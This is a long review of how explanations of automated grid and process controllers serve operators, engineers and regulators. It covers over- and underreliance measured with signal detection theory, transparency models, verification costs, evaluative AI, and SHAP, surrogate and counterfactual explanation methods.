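# What utility engineers and regulators need from explanations of automated control decisions

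## Who acts on automated control decisions, and how good reliance is measured

Electric grids, power stations, chemical plants, air traffic and shipping depend on automated controllers. A controller is any system that chooses or carries out a control action. It may be fixed logic that opens a valve at a set pressure, an optimiser that searches for the cheapest way to run a group of generators, or a model trained on past or simulated data. Some controllers act by themselves, while others recommend actions that a person must approve first. An explanation is information about why the controller chose an action, what the action will do, or how much confidence the controller assigns to that choice.

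People are still accountable for what automated control systems do. An operator may have to approve an action within minutes, and a regulator may have to judge the same action a year later from logs. Both need some account of why the controller chose that action. They can usually get one from a fixed-logic controller by reading its logic, but a trained model has nothing comparable to read, which is why there is interest in explanations. However, an explanation that helps a person catch one wrong action can make another wrong action look justified. Which happens depends a good deal on who reads the explanation, what that person has to decide, and how long they have.

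### The people and what they know

The control-room operator works a shift at the desk and has the authority to act on the plant. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes the job in a grid control room as watching voltage and frequency, balancing generation with demand and responding to outages. The operator decides whether a proposed action goes ahead now.

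The utility engineer usually works away from the control desk, on tomorrow's power flows, equipment limits and the procedures that operators follow. The engineer decides whether a plan or a setting is sound enough to use. An engineer who takes a turn accepting or overriding actions counts as an operator during that time.

A regulator decides whether a company may use a controller and what powers people must keep over it, and later whether the company followed the rules. An accident investigator starts from one event and its records, and has to establish what the controller read and did, what the people on shift could see, and whether they had a real chance to act differently. Both depend on traceability, the ability to reconstruct these facts afterwards. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing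 a regulatory officer inside the decision process to check final decisions against set standards. That could work for a plan made hours ahead, but when an operator has to act within ten minutes, the regulator will normally have only the record.

These people are non-experts only in how the AI works. A grid operator knows which lines overload on a hot afternoon and which generator is slow to start, but usually does not know how a neural network turns measurements into a proposed action. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the overseer of an AI system is typically either an expert in the subject, able to judge whether an output is right, or a specialist trained to detect AI failures. Control rooms have the first kind, who can check an explanation given in terms of the plant but mostly not one given in terms of the model's internals. Labels also matter. The tool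 that Wenskovitch and colleagues tested identified places on the grid by "bus" numbers, which number the connection points in the computer model, and the operator had to translate them into familiar substation names.

The non-experts in most experimental research often know neither the model nor the subject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. An operator has much more to check a recommendation against, so results from these experiments may not carry over to a control room.

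### Accepting, verifying and overriding

Wenskovitch and colleagues trace how a grid operator solves a typical problem manually. Software reports that if a certain transmission line failed, voltage in part of the grid would fall to 0.80 of its normal value. The operator finds the cause, a large load with no voltage support near it, and then works through a series of yes-or-no questions: whether the voltage is below 0.92, whether there are capacitors nearby to switch in, and whether there are generators nearby that are running or could be started. The operator cuts off customers only if none of these options works. The operator tests the solution in a simulator before applying it to the real grid, to make sure that it creates no new violation.

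A recommendation gives the operator a finished answer, where otherwise they would have worked through those questions themselves. To accept it, the operator needs to know whether the action will clear the problem without causing another. To verify it, they need to know what to check and whether checking will take less time than solving the problem unaided. The time and effort of checking is called the verification cost, and it is central to much of the theory of explanation. To override the recommendation, the operator needs to know what to do instead. An operator who suspects that a recommendation is wrong but has no better plan is in a poor position to refuse it. If the action is already under way, the operator also needs to know whether the plant can safely stop halfway.

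Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as summarized by Langer, Lazar and Baum, overseers are expected to be able to interpret a system's outputs, disregard or override them, and stop the system. But EDPS (2025), the EU's data-protection supervisor, warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. Verification also leaves less evidence than the other acts, because an operator who checked every figure and one who pressed "accept" out of habit can leave the same entry in the log.

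### Time, and what happens if nobody responds

A protective relay typically takes no more than tens of milliseconds to detect a short circuit and signal a circuit breaker to disconnect the faulty line. Nobody can accept or override an action that fast, so any explanation comes afterwards, when the operator must decide whether to put the line back into service and the engineer must decide whether the relay's settings were right.

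In real-time operation, a person can still act, but often has little time. The operations manual in the study by Wenskovitch and colleagues gave operators 15 minutes to deal with a predicted voltage below 0.92 times normal, and 30 minutes for one above 1.10 times normal. In that time the operator has to notice the problem, choose an action and coordinate it with others, so only part of it is available for reading an explanation. An air traffic controller or a ship's officer may have only seconds in total. In these settings, an explanation has to help someone choose an action and be quick enough to read that they still have time to take it.

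Engineers have more time to weigh options when they are planning ahead. GridOptions, an AI tool in the control room of a transmission company, proposes ways to prevent congestion (lines or transformers carrying more than their safe limit) within a 24-hour forecast. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, it shows several plans side by side with their advantages and disadvantages. An engineer with hours to decide can compare them and run further simulations, but the same display could be a burden to an operator with four minutes left.

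The effect of limited time also depends on who must act first. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from AI-assisted human control, where a person carries out every action, to full AI-based control, where people step in when something fails. GridOptions is at the human-controlled end of this range. For the operator, a practical way to distinguish these arrangements is by what happens if they do nothing. When automation only recommends, no action follows and the overload remains, but when it acts unless someone stops it, an operator who was busy at another screen has in effect accepted the action. That operator needs to know that an action is coming, and when, before they need the reasons for it.

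### Counting good and bad reliance

Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepted, and underreliance is the share of right ones that the operator rejected. Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Measuring reliance this way requires establishing afterwards which recommendations were right. Human-factors researchers, including Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, use the older terms misuse for overreliance and disuse for underreliance.

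Many studies report a simpler measure, the share of final decisions that were correct. Raees and Papangelis found this accuracy figure in 16 of the 22 studies they examined. It can leave out a lot. In an invented example, an operator receives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Adding an explanation increases the number of right recommendations the operator accepts from 68 to 76, and the number of wrong ones from 8 to 12.

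| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 84 |
| Underreliance | 15% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| Cost, if accepting a wrong action costs 10 and rejecting a right one costs 1 | 92 | 124 |

With the explanation, accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but the operator goes from rejecting most of the wrong actions to accepting most of them. Accuracy still rises because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones four to one, so eight more correct acceptances outweigh four more bad ones. A report that considered only accuracy would therefore recommend the explanation.

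Did the explanation help the operator tell right from wrong, or did it only make the operator readier to say yes? Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as picking out a faint tone in noise, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The model supposes that each recommendation leaves the operator with an impression of how sound it looks. Right recommendations look sounder on average, but the two groups overlap, and the operator accepts whatever looks sounder than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

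d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of correct recommendations that are accepted, and F is the share of wrong ones that are accepted. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Without the explanation, z(H) − z(F) is z(0.85) − z(0.40) = 1.04 + 0.25 = 1.29. With it, the difference is z(0.95) − z(0.60) = 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39.

Sensitivity has barely changed, but the threshold has shifted a lot towards agreeing. The usual measure of the threshold is c, which is minus the average of z(H) and z(F) and is negative when a person leans towards agreeing. It fell from −0.39 to −0.95. An operator who learned nothing from the explanation, and simply became agreeable enough to accept 76 of the 80 right recommendations, would have accepted about 13 of the wrong ones, close to the 12 that the operator with the explanation accepted.

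Even the small gain in sensitivity might be noise. With only 20 wrong recommendations, the standard error of each d′ is more than 0.3, several times the difference between the two values. Such studies generally have this problem because good automation seldom makes enough errors to study. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, set their automated adviser to be right only 75% of the time, partly to get enough data on wrong advice.

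Whether greater readiness to agree is a fault depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If both kinds are equally harmful, the explanation helped, because errors fell from 20 to 16. *Beyond AI advice*, a 2026 paper, examines a related case in which all errors count equally. It compares taking AI advice with a scheme in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person settles disagreements. When the AI was more accurate than the person, readily accepting its advice could lead to fewer errors than that scheme, even for people who were poor at spotting bad advice.

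With control actions, one kind of error can be much more harmful than the other. Suppose accepting a wrong action does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The total harm is then 8 × 10 + 12 = 92 without the explanation and 12 × 10 + 4 = 124 with it. The break-even ratio is two to one, and above that the explanation makes things worse. At ten to one, an operator who rejected everything would do better than either, with a total of 80. An operator with the original sensitivity and a threshold suited to this ratio would do better still, at about 60, by accepting roughly 38 of the right recommendations and fewer than 2 of the wrong ones. The ratio can also run the other way. If a line is about to overload and the recommended action is the only one available in time, wrongly refusing it may be the more harmful mistake.

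The invented numbers resemble some real results from *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 73 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions, with an automated adviser that was right 80% of the time. Transparency is how much of the automation's goals, reasoning and predicted results a person can see. With more transparency, the students accepted 92% of right advice, up from 88%. Their sensitivity did not change reliably, while c went from −0.30 to −0.48, which means they tended to agree more. However, Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 paper cites two earlier studies in which more transparency raised both sensitivity and the tendency to agree.

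Grid problems rarely have a single right answer, which complicates these tallies. Wenskovitch and colleagues call establishing one a major challenge, so they scored solutions by how far the grid still exceeded its limits afterwards and how much the operator had to change. The tallies also don't show what the operator would have done alone. Someone who accepts a correct recommendation may already have had the same plan, in which case the tool didn't change the decision. Many experiments therefore ask for a decision both before and after showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use the first answer: how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right keep their answer despite incorrect advice. These measures are more informative, but they require a complete first decision, and an operator with only a few minutes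 may not have time to make one.

### Why a trust rating is no substitute

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does with each recommendation. Asking people how far they trust a tool is much easier than counting their decisions, but a single rating at the end of a shift cannot show whether the operator accepted the right recommendations. Nor is any rating correct in itself. An operator who gives full marks to a tool that is right 80% of the time may also accept all of its errors.

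Trust and dependence also differ in practice. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people to judge whether images held more blue or more orange squares, with help from an automated aid. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Participants' willingness to switch to the aid's answer followed its accuracy, rising in one group and falling in the other, although the trend within each group was weak. Their trust ratings stayed flat. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, greater transparency led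 people to accept more correct advice but did not change their trust ratings.

People rely on automation for reasons other than trust, such as the risk involved or their own ability to do the task by hand. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how difficult tasks can increase reliance while lowering trust. People may rely more on automation when a problem is beyond them, but think less of it because of the mistakes it makes on hard problems. An operator with five minutes left to deal with an unfamiliar fault may well follow a tool that they would rate poorly on a questionnaire.

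## What theory and task analysis say an explanation must contain

A controller's records may hold hundreds of measurements, the options it rejected and the forecasts behind each option. An operator has time to read only a little of this, so someone must choose what to show. Theorists approach that choice differently depending on what they think the operator does with an explanation.

### Goals, reasons and predicted results

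*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army, proposed the SAT model, which much of the research on transparency uses. The model was meant for soldiers who supervise robots and planning software. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and the SAT model divides information about the automation along similar lines. The messages below are invented examples for a tool that proposes a way to relieve an overloaded power line.

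| Level | Content | Control-room example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and proposed action | "To relieve line 14, cut output at Northfield by 60 MW and raise it at Eastgate by the same amount." |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | "Eastgate can respond in 8 minutes. Millbrook is cheaper but needs 25, and line 14 reaches its limit in 15." |
| 3 | Predicted result and uncertainty | "Line 14 should settle at 91% of its limit, with a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding 100% if the wind picks up." |

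Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and the predicted result may be enough. The operator in the example could then act without knowing why the tool chose Eastgate. But suppose the operator knows that a pump failure has slowed Eastgate down this week. The operator would see from the 8-minute figure that the tool is using outdated information, but would not see this from the prediction alone. Leaving out the reasons saves reading time but removes some chances to catch an error.

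They also don't expect transparency to raise trust, since an operator who sees more of how an unreliable tool works should trust it less. They expect the extra information to add to the operator's workload, although a tool that calculates the likely results takes over some of the work.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants for the US Department of Energy, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) criticised the model and found that designers had interpreted its levels inconsistently. Some interfaces displayed information at the wrong level or repeated it at several levels, and designs differed even within the laboratory that had produced the model. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), an earlier review of five studies, gives examples. Moving from medium to high transparency added the uncertainty of the plan in one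 study, the predicted use of resources in another, and the time of a report in a third. A finding that "high transparency" helps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what information the interface displayed.

Skraaning and colleagues also thought the evidence was weak and concluded that it was premature to treat the model as validated. Performance improved with each level in some experiments but not in others. Few experiments measured situation awareness, and those that did found small effects or none.

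Chen and other researchers had defended it two years earlier, in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). In two experiments with a planning tool, people made the best decisions when they saw all three levels, though in one experiment they also took longer. But the article also describes a case in which more detail did harm. Participants guided a convoy using software that recommended route changes. Giving a reason, such as dense fog ahead, improved their choices and made them less complacent, but adding that the fog report was an hour old cancelled the benefit. The researchers thought people found the report's age hard to interpret, which is plausible because the fog might have lifted since.

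Chen and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly to the 2020 critique. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) come closest to an answer in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, eight of which used the SAT model. They found a general trend towards better situation awareness and performance with greater transparency, without extra workload, when people responded to proposals or supervised automation. This is some support for showing people more of the automation. But a review that pools such different designs can't establish which level of the model produced the improvement, and only one of the 17 experiments concerned nuclear power. For a control room, the model is probably more useful as a checklist of possible content than as a rule about how much to show.

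### Two opposite meanings of "transparency"

Skraaning and colleagues also point out that engineers use the word "transparency" for two opposite things. In human-factors research, it means that people can see into the automation, as in the SAT model. In fields such as remote control and computer networking, it means that the technology works so smoothly people see through it and forget it is there. Someone using a well-designed remote manipulator, for example, feels as if they are handling the object directly. A utility that asks a supplier for transparent automation could therefore get the opposite of what it wanted. Skraaning and colleagues would prefer the word "apparency" for the first meaning.

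Unnoticed automation is sometimes the better choice. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects a loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year, and a driver in a skid would gain nothing from having each correction explained. Most protective relays work similarly. But this works only if the person never has to step in. Boeing made that assumption about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, and pilots in two fatal accidents fought a system they did not understand.

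Making everything visible would overload operators, and nobody can fully follow a large trained model. Skraaning and colleagues therefore suggest "attainable comprehension", in which operators get a simplified rationale that they can use to judge the automation's decisions without fully understanding how it works.

### Why supervisors lose the ability to step in

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. The operator is left with an "arbitrary collection of tasks", mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

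Taking over from automation requires skill with the controls and the ability to diagnose the fault. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so even an experienced operator may have lost them after years of monitoring. They may then correct too strongly or too late and set the plant oscillating. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, and the unusual actions this requires demand more skill than normal running.

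The operator also loses track of the plant. Manual control forces an operator to notice each change, but under automation a missed change has no consequences until the automation fails. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

An explanation can restore some of an operator's understanding of what the process is doing, but it can't replace practice at controlling it. To restore that understanding, it has to cover what the automation has been doing as well as what it proposes next. For example, a controller might keep the level in a leaking tank steady by opening the supply valve further and further. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open. An operator who takes over then first needs to know that the valve can't open any further,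 which a description of the controller's goal and reasoning might omit.

### When a recommendation is worth checking

While the SAT model starts from what there is to know about the automation, Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, start from the decision. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify whether the recommendation is right. In their main example, an AI answers that a maze has a route to the exit. A person would have to solve the maze to check that answer, unless the AI also draws the route, which the person can trace in seconds.

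Many control problems, like the maze, are harder to solve than to check. If an operator may change any three of 100 switches to clear an overload on a grid, there are 161,700 combinations to search, but testing a recommended one takes only one power-flow simulation. If the explanation lists the predicted load on each line, the operator can compare those loads with the simulation's results. A ranking of the measurements that most influenced the model does not help with this check, because it does not show whether the overload will clear.

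Such checks have limits. Fok and Weld note that a route to one of three exits does little to show which exit is nearest, and that the person needs to see the shortest route to each. Similarly, a simulation can confirm that an action will clear an overload but not that it is the cheapest way to do so. If the tool and the simulator use the same faulty measurement, the check will not reveal the error.

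Fok and Weld support their argument with a tally of 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation made checking possible in five of the tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw recommendations with confidence scores but no explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known, and many of the tasks, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend, had answers that nobody could have checked at the time.

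For a single decision, they consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. An operator who can confirm that the action will clear the overload does not need an accurate account of how the model found it. An engineer deciding whether to keep the tool in service needs that account, because a model that was right for a bad reason may be wrong in later cases.

Even an easy check takes time, and one can write the trade-off as an inequality. Checking pays when

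p × s × L > c × v

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, s is the chance that checking finds the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong recommendation, c is the cost of each minute of delay, and v is the number of minutes the check takes. The left side is the average loss that checking avoids, and the right side is the cost of checking. If p is 0.2, s is 0.6, L is 50 and c is 2, the left side is 6 and the right side is 2v, so checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than three minutes.

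If checking a recommendation without an explanation takes five minutes, the check costs 10 and avoids an average loss of 6, so the operator would do better to accept the recommendation unchecked. An explanation that cuts the time to two minutes, including the time spent reading it, makes the check worthwhile. But if the explanation is so persuasive that the operator finds only 30% of the errors, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than a minute and a half, so two minutes is too long.

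Information about confidence instead changes p, the operator's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. If a third of the recommendations have a 50% chance of being wrong and the rest have a 5% chance, the average is still 20%. An operator who can tell the two groups apart should be willing to spend up to seven and a half minutes checking a doubtful recommendation, but no more than 45 seconds on any of the others.

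Fok and Weld call the usual way of counting overreliance "outcome-graded" because it depends on whether the recommendation proved correct. They prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, which depends on whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to outperform them. By that standard, an operator can be right to accept an action that turns out to be wrong. This seems fairer to operators, but it is harder to apply afterwards because an investigator has to reconstruct what the operator could have known.

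The inequality treats every minute of delay as equally harmful, but if a line will disconnect in ten minutes, the eleventh minute does far more harm than the first. It also assumes that an operator who finds an error avoids the whole loss, although they may have no better action ready. It ignores false alarms too. If checking leads the operator to reject 5% of the right recommendations, with a loss of 20 each time, the average benefit falls from 6 to 5.2 and the time limit to 2.6 minutes. Operators seldom know p or s, least of all for failures that have never happened. p and s may also be related, since a problem that causes the tool to err may well cause the person checking it to err too.

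Another problem is that the formula treats each decision separately. An operator who followed it with a very reliable tool would almost never check anything, and would gradually lose the skill on which s depends. If Bainbridge is right, some checks are worth making for practice, even when the formula does not justify them.

### One recommendation, or evidence on several options

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, questions whether the tool should recommend anything. He imagines two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI resembles Bluster, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, may narrow the options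 but does not pick one. For the overloaded line, the display would show Eastgate, Millbrook and perhaps a switching action, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The GridOptions tool, which shows several plans side by side, comes fairly close to this.

Miller bases his case on the observation that experts tend to think of a likely answer from experience and then test it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that only gives reasons for its own recommendation does not help experts do this.

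Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate such evidence with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and an observation x, it is

log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

The weight of an observation is the natural logarithm of its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the level reading in a tank is falling and the operator suspects a faulty sensor. The outflow is steady, which is three times as likely if the sensor is faulty, so the weight is 1.1. But a second sensor shows the same fall, which is one-sixteenth as likely if the first is faulty, so the weight is −2.8. The total is −1.7, which cuts the odds of a faulty sensor to less than a fifth of what they were. Adding the weights assumes that the observations are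 independent once the cause is known, and readings from the same plant often are not. The method also suits diagnosis better than choosing an action, because that choice also depends on predicted consequences.

Le and colleagues tested evaluative AI on people estimating house prices. People who saw evidence on every option agreed with the model's wrong answers 53% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw a recommendation. They also disagreed with its right answers more often, 24% of the time compared with 18%. The model was wrong on half of the questions, which favours evaluative AI. If the same percentages held in a control room and both errors did equal harm, evaluative AI would do less harm than recommendations only if the tool was wrong more than about 24% of the time. If accepting a wrong action did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, that threshold would fall to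 about 3%.

Letting people explore the evidence themselves may also be slower. Le and colleagues found no difference in time, but in a word-puzzle experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), decisions took 48.5 seconds on average this way and 28.9 seconds when people got a recommendation. Accuracy was about the same, although recommendations made people say yes on less evidence.

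*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for keeping recommendations. In the study, 35 medical professionals had limited time to decide on treatment for simulated trauma patients. They made better decisions when an AI gave them information and a recommendation than when they had no AI support, while information alone did not significantly help. But results with and without the recommendation did not differ significantly when participants had the information, so the recommendation may not have caused the improvement.

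Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent, consequential decisions that leave time to explore, and he expects it to take more mental effort. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. His conditions fit an engineer planning tomorrow's power flows much better than an operator with a few minutes left. That operator might do better with a single recommendation, the strongest evidence against it, and the next best option. This would give the operator one specific thing to check and something to do if the check fails. For line 14, the evidence and the alternative could be as short as "Fails if Eastgate takes more than 15 minutes; the alternative is to disconnect 40 MW of load."

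## How explanations of a controller are produced, and whether they are accurate

Some methods produce evidence about the controller, while others produce evidence about the grid. The difference is easy to miss because both kinds can appear on the screen under the heading "why".

In a hypothetical case, a power line carries 540 MW against a limit of 500 MW. A trained controller proposes to lower generator G1 by 100 MW and raise generator G2 by 100 MW. Each megawatt taken off G1 reduces the flow on the line by 0.4 MW, and each megawatt added at G2 reduces it by another 0.1 MW. The proposal would therefore cut the flow by 40 + 10 = 50 MW, to 490 MW. A third generator, G3, has 250 MW of spare capacity but is in a worse location, where each added megawatt increases the flow on the line by 0.3 MW.

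### One action explained in five ways

The times below are rough estimates for an engineer who has these sensitivities and a grid simulator to hand.

| Form | What the engineer sees | What the engineer can check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of inputs | "Flow on the line: 70. Spare capacity at G2: 30." | Whether the two measurements are right, but not whether the action will work | Seconds |
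| If-then rule | "If the line is above 500 MW and G2 has 100 MW spare, move 100 MW from G1 to G2." | Whether the conditions hold now; whether the controller really follows the rule takes a study of many decisions | Seconds for the conditions, hours or days for the rule |
| Contrast | "Why not G3? It would have to supply 400 MW and has 250." | G3's spare capacity and one division | Under a minute |
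| Before and after | "Line: 540 MW now, 490 MW after. No other line exceeds its limit." | The same action in the control room's own simulator | A minute or two |
| Alternatives | The table below | Any row, in the same simulator | A minute or two per row |

| Action | Flow on the line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 540 MW | 40 MW over the limit |
| G1 down 100, G2 up 100 | 490 MW | 10 MW below the limit |
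| G1 down 80, G2 up 80 | 500 MW | At the limit, with no margin |
| G1 down 250, G3 up 250 | 515 MW | Still 15 MW over, with G3 at its maximum |

The ranking helps least with the decision at hand. An engineer can confirm that the line carries 540 MW, but no instrument gives a value to compare with the number 70. The contrast is much easier to check. Moving a megawatt from G1 to G3 relieves the line by only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 MW, so removing the 40 MW overload would take a shift of 400 MW. Only the table of alternatives, a form that GridOptions also uses, shows that 80 MW would have been just enough and that the last 20 MW is a safety margin.

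However, only the ranking and the rule are about the controller. The contrast, the simulation and the table can justify the action, but they don't explain why the controller chose it, because they would be just as true if it had picked G2 at random.

### Shapley values

The scores of 70 and 30 are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the controller's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between its action now and its action under typical conditions. The software starts with every input at a typical value and switches them to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the action changes at each switch. The change depends on the order of switching, so the software averages over all possible orders. For input j the result is

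φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

F is the full set of inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out j. f(S) is the controller's output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

Suppose the controller reads only the line's flow and G2's spare capacity, and f is the number of megawatts it takes off G1. If both inputs are at typical values, the controller moves nothing. If the flow is at its actual value of 540 MW but G2 has only its typical 40 MW to spare, it moves 40 MW. If G2 has its actual, ample capacity but the flow is typical, it again moves nothing. If both inputs are at their actual values, it moves 100 MW. Switching the flow from its typical to its actual value therefore adds 40 MW if it is switched first and 100 MW if it is switched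 second, an average of 70 MW. Switching the spare capacity adds nothing if it is switched first and 60 MW if it is switched second, an average of 30 MW.

Two inputs give four combinations to run, but 20 inputs give more than a million, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample. These programs usually belong to the SHAP family, and most of the attribution work covered in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them. Researchers trained most of the controllers discussed below with reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a score.

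Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for three 30 kW air compressors that serve a tool factory. On one representative day of factory data, it would have used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. SHAP ranked air pressure as the most influential input overall, usually followed by the demand forecast, which makes physical sense. A second method, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, gave mostly similar results. But in one configuration, one compressor's load scored 28% as high as pressure under SHAP, just above the nearest demand forecast, and only 8% as high under the second method. An engineer checking how much the controller relies on that load would therefore get a different answer from each method.

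Their scores also explain the sum of all the compressors' settings. That is reasonable for machines that all push air into the same tank, but it would fail in the power-line example, where the controller lowers G1 by 100 MW and raises G2 by 100 MW, so the changes sum to zero. If the controller always balances its changes, the sum is zero in every situation and every input gets a score of zero. A grid controller needs a separate set of scores for each generator.

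*Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, by Stobert, Lademann and colleagues, describes a controller for a cooling system at a metal-processing plant. Compared with conventional rules, it cut energy costs by 29% in training and by 15.7% in a year outside its training data. SHAP attributed its decisions mostly to temperatures inside the system, with little influence from the weather or the price of electricity. The weak response to price is a little surprising in a controller that saves money. Timing electricity use around prices may save little at that plant, or the controller may be missing savings, and we can't tell which from the ranking. Bezold and colleagues did not test their rankings on operators, and the evidence from the cooling system also comes from analysing the controller rather than from operators.

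### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the controller. To build one, the software runs the controller in many situations, records the controller's action in each, and fits a decision tree to the records. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through it is an if-then rule like the one in the table.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree to copy a neural network that relieves overloads by switching connections inside substations. Their simulated grid had 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible actions. They fitted the tree, with at most 100 end points, to the network's choices in situations where at least one line was above 85% of its limit. The tree picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations. But two of the 219 actions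 dominated the network's choices, so a copy could score well by getting those two right and still fail in the rare cases that matter most.

The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar (a common connection point inside a substation) each piece of equipment was using. An engineer who read the tree's rules would often predict the right action, but for a reason the network did not use. If the line loadings then changed while the connections stayed the same, the engineer might not expect the network to act, even though it was about to.

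A utility could avoid this mismatch by running the tree itself as the controller, since its rules would then be the actual logic. In the simulation, the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for the network and 3 when nobody acted, although in one trial it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The network had not finished learning, which may be why a simple copy could outperform it. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for a battery in an office building, where the original controller outperformed the trees. A readable controller may therefore perform better or worse than the one it replaces. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest using the tree for decision support but did not have operators use it.

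### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the situation that would have changed the decision. To find one for a trained controller, software makes small changes to the inputs and reruns the controller, searching for the smallest change that switches its action. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers had so far applied this to controllers trained by trial and error only in simple settings such as Atari games. Power grids are harder because their inputs can't vary independently. For example, the flow on a line can't drop by 30 MW unless a generator, a load or another line changes too.

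The method is further along for optimisers, whose goals and limits are written down. Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, answer questions such as "Why was this generator not dispatched?" by searching for the smallest change in demand that would have brought it in:

minimise Σ |d_i − d_i⁰|, such that the cheapest schedule for demand d runs the generator at P or more

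Here d_i⁰ is the actual demand at place i, d_i is the altered demand, and P is the output that the questioner expected. One optimisation is nested inside another because each altered demand has its own cheapest schedule. In a small example, the cheapest generator could supply 500 MW but ran at only 234 MW. The search found that it would have run at 400 MW if demand at one place had been 190 MW instead of 140 MW. This change relieved a different line from the one with the highest congestion price, so an engineer going by the prices alone would probably have looked at the wrong line.

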